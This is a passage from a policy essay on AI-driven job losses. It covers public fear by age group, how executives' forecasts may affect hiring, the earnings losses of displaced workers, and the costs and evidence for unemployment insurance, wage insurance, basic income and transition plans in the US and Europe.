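Fear of automation faded after the 1960s scare, when the expected job losses didn't come. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* reports that the share of worried workers stayed between 13 and 17 per cent until 2021, then jumped to 22 per cent in 2023. It fell to 20 per cent in 2025, before the latest rise. A separate Gallup survey with Bentley University found that attitudes to AI improved for two years and then worsened in 2026, especially among young adults.

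The clearest evidence comes from comparing age groups. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

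Over three years, concern has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and risen by about as much among the under-30s. This question covers every kind of concern about AI, but expectations of job losses have also risen more among the under-30s. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years rose from 61 per cent in 2024 to 73 per cent in 2026, compared with a rise from 69 to 72 per cent among those aged 50 to 64.

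Concern has grown most among people close in age to the group with the clearest shortage of jobs, and has faded in a group that has seen little harm. This roughly fits the idea that people are responding to their own circumstances. It suggests that fear will fade if young people's job prospects recover, and will probably spread to older workers if job losses do.

### What executives' predictions do

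In the British survey, 56 per cent of the public agreed with Amodei's 2025 prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Only 25 per cent agreed with the World Economic Forum's prediction that AI would create twice as many jobs as it displaced by 2030. Bobby Duffy, who directs the Policy Institute at King's, calls the public's fear "perhaps no surprise" given predictions like Amodei's.

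Executives' warnings may have added to the fear, but what people see at work probably matters more. Amodei gave his warning in May 2025, yet when Gallup asked its annual question about obsolete jobs that August, fewer workers were worried than in 2023. The jump came over the following year, when AI improved a great deal and several large companies announced layoffs. Golin and Rauh also found that a figure affected people's views about redistribution slightly more when they thought it came from workers like themselves than from experts.

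The predictions may have more influence on employers. In the British survey, 59 per cent of employers agreed with Amodei's prediction, and 64 per cent said that investors, shareholders or senior leaders were encouraging them to use AI. In the insurer's calculation, a manager who sees a 20 per cent chance that software will take over the trainee's job still hires, but wouldn't at 40 per cent. A confident forecast from a well-known executive could easily raise a manager's estimate by that much. If enough managers responded this way, the prediction about entry-level jobs would come partly true because employers believed it.

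Workers and governments need early warning if the forecasts are right, so asking executives to keep quiet would be a poor solution. Executives could help by giving a date, a probability and a definition of a lost job. Amodei's warning had a date but no probability, so listeners could take it as anything from a remote risk to a near certainty. Researchers could measure the effect of forecasts on hiring directly by randomly assigning managers different forecasts to read and counting the junior posts they advertise over the next year.

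## Income support between jobs

The fifth premise is that income support and planning can prevent a backlash. Income support is most likely to do so if it covers a good part of what displaced workers lose. That loss is usually more than the wages they miss while out of work, because many take a lower-paid job afterwards and their earnings stay lower for years.

### What displaced workers lose

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) studied people who lost long-held jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s. Their earnings initially fell by more than half. Five years later, they were still losing about 30 per cent of their former pay compared with similar workers who had kept their jobs. Later research found that this gap hardly closed over the next five years.

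Pennsylvania's heavy industry was collapsing at the time, so these losses may be unusually large. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national Social Security records to follow men aged 50 or under who had at least three years with a firm and left when it cut its staff by 30 per cent or more. In the first year, men displaced while the economy was growing lost 25 per cent of their former pay, and those displaced in a recession lost 39 per cent. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still about 10 per cent for the first group and 15 to 20 per cent for the second.

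Davis and von Wachter added up these losses over 20 years, discounting later ones by 5 per cent a year. The total came to 1.4 years' pay if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when the man lost his job, and 2.8 years' pay if it was above 8 per cent. For someone on $90,000, that is $126,000 or $252,000. If AI displaced many people at once, each would probably lose more than in a good job market, and a benefit designed for ordinary times would cover a smaller share of the loss.

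Some layoffs do less damage than this, because many people quickly find similar work. Nearly two thirds of Americans who lost a job they had held for at least three years between 2023 and 2025 were working again by January 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, 2026). But 17 per cent of the displaced men and 14 per cent of the displaced women had left the labour force.

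There is less evidence on professionals, and it is mildly encouraging. Goldman Sachs followed more than 20,000 people in surveys covering four decades. According to the CHRO Association, a group for personnel executives, workers displaced by technology took longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and their pay dropped by over 3 per cent more. But Fortune (2026) reports that young, urban and college-educated workers lost about half as much over the following decade as others displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily and moved into analytical work that the technology of the time made more valuable.

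AI can do some of that analytical work, so a displaced analyst in 2030 may not be able to move into it. Older professionals already have fewer options. After the 2008 financial crisis, displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were about 16 percentage points less likely to find a job than those aged 35 to 44, according to research cited by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

### Six kinds of support

Unemployment insurance replaces part of a laid-off worker's wages for a limited time. Severance is money an employer pays to staff it dismisses, and American law doesn't generally require it. Wage insurance covers part of the difference in pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work, and a job guarantee offers a public job to anyone who wants one. A dividend shares out the income of a public investment fund or the revenue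 from a tax on AI.

| Measure | Recipients | Starts and stops | Incentive to take a job | Reaches graduates never hired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment insurance | Laid-off workers with enough recent wages | Soon after a claim, then up to 26 weeks in most states | Weaker, because a job ends the benefit | No |
| Severance | Staff whose employer offers it | At dismissal, often as one payment | Little change if it is a lump sum | No |
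| Wage insurance | Displaced workers who accept lower pay | At the new job, for up to two years | Stronger | No |
| Basic income | Everyone, or every adult | No end date | Somewhat weaker, because people need wages less | Yes |
| Job guarantee | Anyone who takes a public job | While they hold the job | Strong for public work, but leaves less time to look for other work | Yes |
| Dividend | Every resident or adult | Usually once a year, while revenue lasts | Little change if it is small | Yes |

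Suppose a worker who used to earn $90,000 a year, or about $1,730 a week, is offered a job at $65,000, or $1,250 a week. If she is receiving $865 a week in unemployment insurance, taking the job raises her income by only $385 a week. If wage insurance pays half the gap between her old and new wages, it adds $240 a week, and the gain rises to $625. A basic income doesn't change the gain, because she receives it whether or not she takes the job, but it means she can afford to wait longer for a better offer.

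### A $90,000 worker who ends up on $65,000

Suppose this worker is a claims analyst who spent ten years with an insurer. She is out of work for nine months, which costs her $67,500 in pay, and then earns $25,000 a year less than before. Two years after her layoff, she has lost $98,750 in total.

Her unemployment benefit depends heavily on where she lives. Florida pays at most $275 a week, for 12 weeks when unemployment in the state is low. California pays at most $450 a week, about a quarter of her old wage, for up to 26 weeks. Massachusetts pays half of a worker's former wage, up to a maximum of more than $1,000 a week, so she would get $865. In all three states, the benefit would run out before she found work.

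The United States offered wage insurance until 2022, as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. The insurance paid half the gap between a worker's old and new wages, up to a total of $10,000 over two years, but only if the new job paid $50,000 or less (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*). Even if she had been over 50 and had lost her job to imports, she would have received nothing, because her new job paid more than that. Without the earnings limit, she would have reached the $10,000 cap after about ten months in the new job. Without the limit or the cap, she would have received about $21,900 over 21 months, because the two-year period began when her unemployment benefits ran out, three months before she found work.

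The table shows what each measure would pay her and the yearly cost if one million or five million people a year had the same experience. The amounts are before tax and exclude administrative costs. The severance figure assumes two weeks' pay for each year of service, and the job guarantee assumes $20 an hour. The basic income is $1,000 a month, and the dividend is $1,000 a year. Both go to all 270 million adults, so their cost doesn't depend on how many people lose their jobs.

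| Measure | Paid to her | Cost for one million a year | Cost for five million a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment insurance, Florida | $3,300 | $3.3 billion | $16.5 billion |
| Unemployment insurance, California | $11,700 | $11.7 billion | $58.5 billion |
| Unemployment insurance, Massachusetts | $22,500 | $22.5 billion | $112.5 billion |
| Severance | $34,600 | $34.6 billion, from employers | $173 billion, from employers |
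| Wage insurance, former US rules | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Wage insurance, no earnings limit | $10,000 | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Wage insurance, no limit or cap | $21,900 | $21.9 billion | $109 billion |
| Job guarantee | $31,200 | $31.2 billion | $156 billion |
| Basic income | $9,000 while out of work, then $12,000 a year | $3.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Dividend | About $750 while out of work | $270 billion | $270 billion |

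One million people a year is close to the slow case, in which 30 per cent of white-collar jobs disappear over ten years. Five million is well above the fast case, in which the same loss takes three years. If every state paid what Massachusetts does and Congress brought back wage insurance without the earnings limit, the analyst would receive $32,500, about a third of what she loses in two years. Paying that amount to one million people a year would cost $32.5 billion, about 0.1 per cent of a $30 trillion economy. For five million, it would cost $162.5 billion, about 0.5 per cent. The basic income would cost about 11 per cent and pay her less during the nine months than unemployment insurance in Massachusetts or even California.

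A dividend of $1,000 a year also looks hard to fund from AI alone for now. It would cost $270 billion a year, more than the entire $225 billion in yearly revenue that Todd forecast for the leading AI companies.

The cost of health insurance could use up much of the support she receives. Americans usually get insurance through their employer, and Edwards (2026), an economist, calls this the main obstacle to any long-term unemployment programme. A laid-off worker can keep the employer's plan but has to pay the employer's share as well as her own. The average family plan cost about $27,000 in 2025, so nine months of cover would cost roughly $20,000, which is nearly all of what Massachusetts would pay her and far more than California would. She could buy a cheaper plan, but a larger cash benefit would still be a poor substitute for insurance that doesn't end with the job.

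Savings would also cover part of the income a 60-year-old loses with her job, but she would then have less for retirement. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* argues that long white-collar displacement would force families to spend their savings, draw on retirement accounts and put off buying a home. A benefit that pays her bills for six months helps her more if it also keeps her from drawing on her pension.

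### Wage insurance

The best evidence on wage insurance comes from Hyman and colleagues, who studied 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could get wage insurance, while younger ones could get only retraining and longer unemployment benefits. Workers displaced just before and just after turning 50 are otherwise much alike, so a difference in how they fare afterwards probably comes from their eligibility for wage insurance.

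Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work and could hide part of the effect. Hyman and colleagues therefore made the same comparison among workers whose firms had applied for trade assistance and been refused. Those workers faced the same change in disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. Subtracting the difference found in this group from the original difference leaves the effect of wage insurance.

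Workers who qualified for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. The difference disappeared after four years, but by then they had earned over $18,000 more than workers slightly too young to qualify, who averaged $68,630 over the same period. Almost all of the gain came from finding work sooner. The insurance did not lead workers into worse jobs, which critics had feared, or into growing industries, which supporters had hoped for.

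The scheme also paid for itself, since the extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits exceeded the payments. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, used data from Virginia and concluded more cautiously that wage insurance and retraining may lead to similar employment and earnings in the long run.

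These results would probably be weaker in a large programme for office workers. Fewer than 0.3 per cent of people filing new unemployment claims qualified for the scheme, so they hardly affected anyone else's chances of finding work. If five million people received wage insurance, many would compete for the same vacancies, and one person's quick return to work could delay another's. Employers might also offer lower pay if they knew the government would cover half the difference between a worker's old and new wages. The people in the study had been earning little since their layoffs, though the effects were similar at all levels of education.

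Eligibility rules strongly affect how many people these schemes help. A Canadian trial paid 75 per cent of the gap between old and new pay but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and few did. A German scheme required approval before the new job started, and few people applied. The American scheme had neither rule, and over 40 per cent of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. The claims analyst in our example would have missed the Canadian deadline by three months.

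### The enlarged unemployment benefits of 2020 and 2021

During the pandemic, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits from late March to July 2020, and $300 a week for most of the period from January to September 2021. With the larger supplement, a Californian who had earned $90,000 would have received $1,050 a week, or 61 per cent of her former wage, up from 26 per cent without it. Benefits replaced an even larger share of wages for lower-paid workers, and Peter Ganong and colleagues calculated that about three quarters of eligible workers could get more from benefits than they had earned.

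Ganong and another group of colleagues examined bank records and found that the supplements raised spending a lot and slowed the return to work only a little, although economists would normally expect such payments to keep many people from taking jobs. In June 2021, about half of the states began ending the extra benefits early. Kyle Coombs and colleagues compared benefit recipients in those states with recipients elsewhere. By early August, the share receiving benefits had dropped by 35 percentage points more in the states that ended the extra benefits early, but the share with a job had risen by only 4.4 points more. On average, people lost $278 a week in benefits and gained $14 a week in earnings.

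Larger benefits discourage some people from working, but ending them mostly makes people poorer. The pandemic was unusual, though, because some people stayed away from work due to illness or closed schools, and everyone knew the extra money would end. A permanent benefit at that level could discourage more people from working.

The pandemic also showed how poorly the state systems cope with a sudden rise in claims. Many states couldn't calculate a different supplement for each worker, so Congress chose a flat amount. The Government Accountability Office, the federal auditor, later estimated that fraud had cost between $100 billion and $135 billion.

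### Basic income trials and job programmes

In the largest recent American trial of guaranteed income, partly funded by Sam Altman, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour force by 2 percentage points and working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Because they worked less, recipients' annual income, not counting the payments, was about $1,500 lower than the comparison group's, a difference equal to about an eighth of the $12,000 they received each year.

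The drop in work during the trial matters, but it is far from the mass withdrawal that opponents predict. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026), for example, warns that if a basic income arrived just as AI removed jobs, many people would stay at home instead of finding what they could do next. The trial may understate the effect of a permanent income, because participants knew the money would stop after three years and few could sensibly give up a career. It also can't show how a displaced lawyer would respond, because its participants were aged 21 to 40 and had low incomes.

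Since 1982, Alaska has paid every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Small universal payments seem to discourage work very little, but they also replace very little of a professional's salary.

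There is less evidence on job guarantees. From October 2020 until spring 2024, a trial in the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for a long time. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that it improved participants' incomes, sense of purpose and social contacts. But the trial covered one small town, and many participants had given up hope of finding work, so it provides little evidence about how a job guarantee would affect accountants who expect to find another job within a year.

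### Graduates who were never hired

Most existing support, including unemployment insurance, doesn't reach young people who have never had a job. This gap matters more as employers hire fewer beginners. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts in industries with widespread AI use was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. That share hardly changed in the economy as a whole.

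Unemployment insurance may be failing to reach other people too. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* finds that claims in 2026 haven't risen with unemployment. This may be because many of the unemployed are new to the labour market, though some people who qualify may also find the application too difficult.

Some governments have paid unemployment benefits to people without a work history. A temporary US programme in 2020 covered people who had been due to start a job and lost it because of the pandemic. Denmark lets new graduates join an unemployment fund within two weeks of finishing their studies and claim a reduced benefit a month later, for up to a year. An American version could require graduates to show that they are looking for work, as other claimants do. Deciding how long to pay is harder, since a benefit that lasted for years could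 make it easier for graduates to turn down jobs outside their field.

### Proposals in 2026

According to Brookings, AI's economic effects were barely on the federal policy agenda before 2026. Proposals have multiplied since, but none of those described here had become law by early December. The United States still relies on state unemployment systems, and it offers displaced workers less support than in 2021 because Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance lapse.

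Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants a national minimum for unemployment benefits, wider eligibility, payments that last longer when layoffs surge, and federal wage insurance. But a trigger based on layoffs would miss a hiring freeze. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan estimates the cost of a new form of insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Litan was already proposing wage insurance in the 1980s.

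A benefit only for people displaced by AI would be hard to administer because officials would have to decide whether AI caused each layoff. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, government investigators had to make the same decision about imports. Hyman and colleagues note that it took considerable judgment to separate the effects of trade from those of automation. The investigators approved about 61 per cent of petitions. Separating the effects of AI from those of high interest rates or past over-hiring would be at least as hard, and employers could help their former staff by blaming AI for every layoff. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours strengthening ordinary unemployment insurance, which pays people whether or not AI caused the layoff. That is the better design, since people have the same living expenses whatever put them out of work.

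Other proposals would raise money from AI. In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposes a tax on AI providers, with higher rates for AI used by large corporations, to pay for jobs for the unemployed. He argues that taxing wages but not AI rewards automation. An employer who replaces our $90,000 analyst with software saves about $6,900 a year in payroll tax. Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, wants to pay people on low and middle incomes a "digital dividend" from the wealth AI creates, according to the university's Ford School.

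The AI companies have offered ideas but few commitments. Anthropic argues that if AI becomes a general substitute for labour, sharing the gains will be harder than producing them. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), by two economists at Google DeepMind, compares eleven policies by how much each would protect people's welfare and their say in society, whether it would still work if AI developed differently, and whether a government could carry it out. Sam Altman has long been interested in a basic income, and Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income". Companies that expect to profit from AI have an interest in the public paying for its side effects, so their proposals are more convincing when they state what they would pay themselves.

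Whether the government could afford these plans depends on how AI changes the economy. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) projects federal debt under different combinations of faster growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a shift of income from workers to owners. Faster growth would raise tax revenue. But the US government gets much of its revenue from taxing wages, so a shift of income towards profits could reduce that revenue just when more people needed help, unless the government also changed what it taxes.

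### What economists and the public prefer

Karger and colleagues also asked about policies in their survey. Economists and the public disagree most about a job guarantee:

| Policy | Economists in favour | Economists opposed | Public in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining | 71.8% | 19.9% | Not reported |
| Basic income | 37.4% | 38.2% | 47.9% |
| Job guarantee | 13.7% | 56.8% | 57.1% |
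| Tax on computing power | Not reported | 45.9% | Not reported |

The economists expected retraining to raise labour force participation by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people, by 2030 if AI advances rapidly. They expected a basic income to lower it by two points. Their support for retraining is stronger than the mixed record of such schemes would suggest, but they gave it only a 10 per cent chance of becoming policy.

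Economists and the public may disagree about a job guarantee because they have different priorities, rather than because one side is ignorant. Economists tend to worry about what the jobs would produce, what they would cost, and whether they would draw people away from private employers. The public may care more about having somewhere to go in the morning. A government that follows the economists would have to persuade voters to accept cash or training, though most would rather have the option of a job.

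### Cash or work

Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden on economic policy, argues in *On AI* (2026) that the goal should be full employment, and that adopting a basic income means accepting mass joblessness instead of preventing it. He agrees that the gains from AI need to be shared, but he objects for the same reason to newer plans that would give every American a dividend or a share in AI companies.

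He gives four reasons. Work provides dignity, purpose and company as well as money. When workers are scarce, they have the bargaining power to demand better pay because they can choose between job offers. Equal payments to everyone would use up money that could create jobs, and would waste the chance to hire people for work the country needs, such as care and education. In an earlier essay for Democracy Journal, he proposed a "people with purpose preference" for national policy.

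Sperling's main historical example is the New Deal. Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending cheques to the unemployed would cost less than housing, feeding and supervising them on public works, but he chose public works anyway. Sperling cites research finding that men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, a public works programme for young men, lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. But this evidence is about manual work in the 1930s, and most of those men had little education or experience, so a 50-year-old accountant is unlikely to gain as much from a year of public work.

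The strongest reply to Sperling comes from Matt Bruenig, who writes about the welfare state. In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026), he notes that most Americans don't have a job at any given time, because they are children, pensioners, carers or students, or are ill or between jobs. Governments already know how to provide for them with pensions, benefits, free schooling and health care. Bruenig argues that if AI makes the country richer, these programmes become easier to pay for, however many people are out of work.

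This reply is more convincing about income than about purpose. Pensioners don't work either, but they expected to stop and didn't lose any standing when they did. A generous benefit alone is therefore unlikely to end the poor health that follows long unemployment. Still, some of that harm comes from lack of money, and cash can deal with that part within weeks.

In *Eduardo Porter is Still Wrong About UBI and AI*, Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, sees it as a floor that protects work and wages, not as a replacement for pay, because people keep it when they take a job. Someone with $1,000 a month from the government can refuse a very bad job, which gives her some of the bargaining power that Sperling wants from a tight labour market. But that amount is far too small to support a former professional. According to the website of the Economic Security Project, which supports such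 payments, trials usually pay no more than about $1,000 a month, which isn't enough to replace work.

Some conservatives reject both approaches. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Solon and Gramm argue that earlier safety nets failed and that new ones could leave millions idle. Wage insurance is good evidence against the first claim, since it got people back to work sooner at no net cost to the government. A Hoover Institution article adds that under a large basic income, the country would lose everything recipients would otherwise have produced. That loss is serious if people's work is still valuable, but if AI can do the same work for a few dollars, the loss is small and the case against paying them is much weaker.

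Public jobs can also start quickly. The Civil Works Administration, another New Deal agency, began in November 1933 and employed about four million people by January. But most of them built roads, schools and drains. Care and teaching jobs require training and background checks, and parents would not want their children looked after by former office workers who were reluctant to take the job.

Sperling and Bruenig largely agree about a worker who is between jobs for nine months, because unemployment insurance and wage insurance help her return to work. Their disagreement matters if the nine months become three years, or if millions of people stop looking. Edwards suggests testing both ideas by letting unemployed workers choose a public job instead of benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps (the national service programme) or temporary work for the census. The number of former office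 workers who chose the job would be better evidence of what they want than a poll.

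## Planning the transition before the losses come

Most income support starts after someone has lost a job. A transition plan is a set of measures agreed before job losses occur, with the signs that start each one and the body responsible for it. For an insurer's claims office, it might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What starts it | Who carries it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | Runs all the time | Statistical agencies, with data from employers and AI companies |
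| Advance notice | The insurer decides to cut posts | The insurer |
| Help finding work | Staff receive notice | The employment service, or a body run by employers and unions |
| Training | An adviser and an employee agree on a course | Colleges and employers |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Unemployment passes a set level | State government |
| Subsidised first jobs | Junior vacancies fall below a set level | State government |

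Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) puts measurement first and proposes that AI companies and the firms that use AI report data to governments. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends frequent surveys of AI use and better tracking of how people move between jobs. AI companies can see which tasks people use their models for long before a statistical agency can, so their data would be useful even if it covered only part of the economy.

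### Automatic triggers

A trigger is a rule that starts a measure when a statistic passes a set level, without waiting for a new law. The United States already has one for unemployment benefits. Under the standard rule, a state pays 13 extra weeks when the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5 per cent and is at least a fifth higher than in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment stayed high but stopped rising, so the second condition would have ended the extra weeks. Congress let states compare with three years earlier instead.

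Congress could write a similar rule for AI that extends benefits from 26 weeks to 39 once unemployment among recent graduates in exposed occupations has stayed above 7 per cent for three months. If the monthly survey reaches 1,000 of these graduates, sampling error alone will typically move the measured rate by nearly a percentage point either way.

| True unemployment rate | Chance that one monthly figure is above 7% | Chance that three in a row are |
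| --- | --- | --- |
| 6.0% | 9% | Under 0.1% |
| 6.8% | 40% | 6% |
| 8.0% | 88% | 68% |

The three-month condition prevents most false alarms, but if unemployment jumps to 8 per cent, there is still about one chance in three that the rule misses it in the first three months. (The table treats each month's errors as independent. Real surveys return to the same households, so an unlucky sample can last for several months.)

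Even a perfect survey would be late for some people. A Floridian who loses her job on 1 July can run out of benefits around the end of September, and the September figures don't come out until October.

A hiring freeze might not trigger the rule at all. The US household survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked isn't counted in an exposed occupation. A fall in junior vacancies would be a better trigger for measures meant to help such graduates.

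Real changes unrelated to AI can also cause false alarms. Chandar (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Trends*, finds that the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations shrinks from 19 to 9 per cent after accounting for interest rates, education and remote work. A trigger set at 15 per cent would have gone off on the first figure but not the second. The second figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because if AI mainly affects graduates, accounting for education could remove part of its effect.

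A law that relied on a single AI exposure score to decide which occupations get help could choose the wrong ones. Lund and colleagues describe research in which different exposure scores agreed only weakly and sometimes contradicted each other, while a combination of five predicted unemployment risk much better than any one of them.

How sensitive a trigger should be depends on the policy it starts. Thirteen extra weeks of unemployment benefits for 100,000 people at $450 a week cost $585 million. If the alarm is false, the public still pays that money to unemployed people who need it, whereas a late alarm leaves them without it. This favours a low threshold for extending benefits. A ban on automation in an industry would do much more harm if the alarm were false, so it should require stronger evidence.

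### Notice and reporting laws

Advance notice lets people look for work while they still have a salary. Under federal law, American employers with 100 or more staff must give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, which generally means laying off at least 50 people who make up at least a third of the staff at one site. An insurer that dismisses 20 of the 100 people in a claims office doesn't have to give any notice, and neither does one that stops hiring.

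Sixty days' pay for an analyst on $90,000 comes to about $15,000. The employer gets some work in return, though probably less than usual from someone who knows she is leaving. Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues found that Swedish workers just old enough to qualify for a longer notice period lost less in earnings and moved into better-paid jobs than workers slightly too young to qualify. The main risk is that employers who expect long, expensive notice periods will hire fewer permanent staff.

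Reporting laws cost less but depend on honest answers. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers who file layoff notices whether automation was a reason. In nearly a year, none of the roughly 160 companies that filed said yes. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large employers report AI-related layoffs and also hiring freezes, where they leave positions empty because of AI. Managers would still have to know, and admit, why a position is empty. Governments would learn more by asking for verifiable facts, such as how many people work in each occupation and which tasks software now does.

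### Sweden's job security councils

Swedish employers and unions run job security councils, which help people who lose their jobs to find new ones. The council for white-collar staff in private companies, TRR, dates from 1974. Employers pay for it through collective agreements, traditionally at 0.3 per cent of payroll, or $270 a year for someone on $90,000. A claims analyst with ten years' service would typically get the following:

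| Time since notice | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Weeks 1 to 26 | Full salary during the notice period, paid time off to look for work, and a TRR adviser from the start |
| From week 27 | Unemployment insurance, which TRR tops up for many long-serving workers over 40, and continued advice |
| During or after employment | Up to 44 weeks of full-time study with financial support, if she qualifies |

The American analyst who was out of work for nine months lost $67,500 in pay. If she had received six months' notice and found her next job nine months after receiving it, she would have lost only three months' pay, or $22,500. She might search less urgently while still employed, which would reduce the saving.

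The study support is newer. The government began taking applications in October 2022 from people between 27 and about 62 who had worked for at least eight of the previous 14 years. The state pays a grant of up to 80 per cent of salary, subject to a cap, and offers a loan on top. The councils can add more for people with higher salaries. Applicants don't need to have lost a job, so a clerk who expects software to take over her work can retrain before it does. Demand was so high at the start that many applicants waited months for a decision, some until after their course had begun. The scheme is too new to show whether it raises pay over the long term.

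In 2015 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported that over 80 per cent of displaced Swedish workers found another job within a year. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues later compared seven European countries using the same method in each. Displaced workers lost the least earnings in Sweden and Denmark, and about three times as much in Italy, Spain and Portugal. Neither finding shows how much the councils contributed, because Sweden also has long notice periods, strong unions and a well-educated workforce. TRR's clients are also professionals, many of whom would have found work without it.

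### Denmark, Singapore and Germany

| Country | Main approach | Who pays | What a displaced office worker gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denmark | Fairly easy dismissal, with strong support afterwards | Taxpayers and members of unemployment funds | Up to two years of benefits, with compulsory meetings and courses |
| Singapore | Training throughout working life | Mostly the state | Course credits, and half of former pay during long full-time courses, up to S$3,000 a month |
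| Germany | Shorter hours instead of layoffs | Unemployment insurance contributions from employers and staff | At least 60 per cent of the net pay lost through shorter hours |

The best evidence on job-search help comes from Denmark. In a trial in 2005 and 2006, officials randomly assigned some newly unemployed people to a programme with an early job-search course and frequent meetings. Half of them had left unemployment after 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for those not assigned to it. But Pieter Gautier and colleagues later found that unemployed people in the same areas who weren't in the programme took longer to find work than they had before the trial. Some participants had found work sooner by taking jobs that other unemployed people would otherwise have got.

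A French trial with young graduates had a similar result, and the harm to other job seekers was greatest where jobs were scarce. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on advisers. Advisers can do a lot for a few hundred redundant claims clerks, but if a million people are competing for too few vacancies, better applications mostly change who gets the jobs.

Singapore requires employers with ten or more staff to tell the government about each redundancy within five working days of telling the employee. This rule would cover the 20 layoffs in the claims office that American law misses. The country also gives everyone aged 40 or over S$4,000 in credit for approved courses. The number of people who take courses is easy to publish, but it is weak evidence of whether the courses helped them find better work than they would have found otherwise.

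Germany's short-time work scheme would let an insurer with a fifth less work put all 100 claims staff on a four-day week instead of dismissing 20. The scheme protected many jobs in 2009 and supported about six million workers in April 2020. It suits a temporary fall in demand, but when software takes over drafting letters, that work won't come back. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's version saved jobs during a downturn, but the benefit disappeared once the subsidy ended.

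Since April 2024, Germany has also paid workers at the same rate while they train for a different job with the same employer. The employer pays for the course, and the scheme applies only if structural change threatens the jobs of at least a fifth of the staff, or a tenth in smaller firms. This suits job losses from AI better than ordinary short-time work does, but only if the employer has another job to offer.

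### Who needs help most

Brookings tried to identify the Americans who would struggle most if AI displaced them. Its study scores each occupation for adaptive capacity, based on workers' savings and age, how well their skills transfer to growing occupations, and the population density of the places where they work. It then combines this score with the occupation's exposure to AI.

About 37.1 million people work in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, such as software development, law and financial management. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity to adapt, and 86 per cent of them are women. The largest groups are office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million) and receptionists (just under a million). These 6.1 million workers make up an unusually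 large share of the workforce in college towns and small state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Carson City in Nevada, where a university or a government employs many of the clerks and few other offices are hiring.

The figure of 6.1 million is uncertain. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026), the study's working paper, gives the same number, but the version published as a book chapter gives 3.3 million. Scores for whole occupations also hide large differences between people. For example, a 56-year-old network architect who has spent a whole career at one small company may be worse off than a young clerk in Chicago.

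A bigger limitation is that most of the evidence behind the scores comes from local layoffs. A displaced financial analyst adapts well when other firms still want analysts. If AI affects analysts, accountants and paralegals at the same time, their skills may qualify them only for other shrinking jobs. The study is therefore a good guide to who should get an adviser and extra money first, but weak evidence that the other 26.5 million would be fine in a rapid transition.

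### Whether retraining works

Retraining is popular, but critics often point to disappointing results from American programmes, according to Work Shift. Roodman and Massenkoff's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* uses 56 randomised studies to examine whether retraining could cope with large disruption from AI. Results differ so much between programmes that an average would be a poor guide to any one of them.

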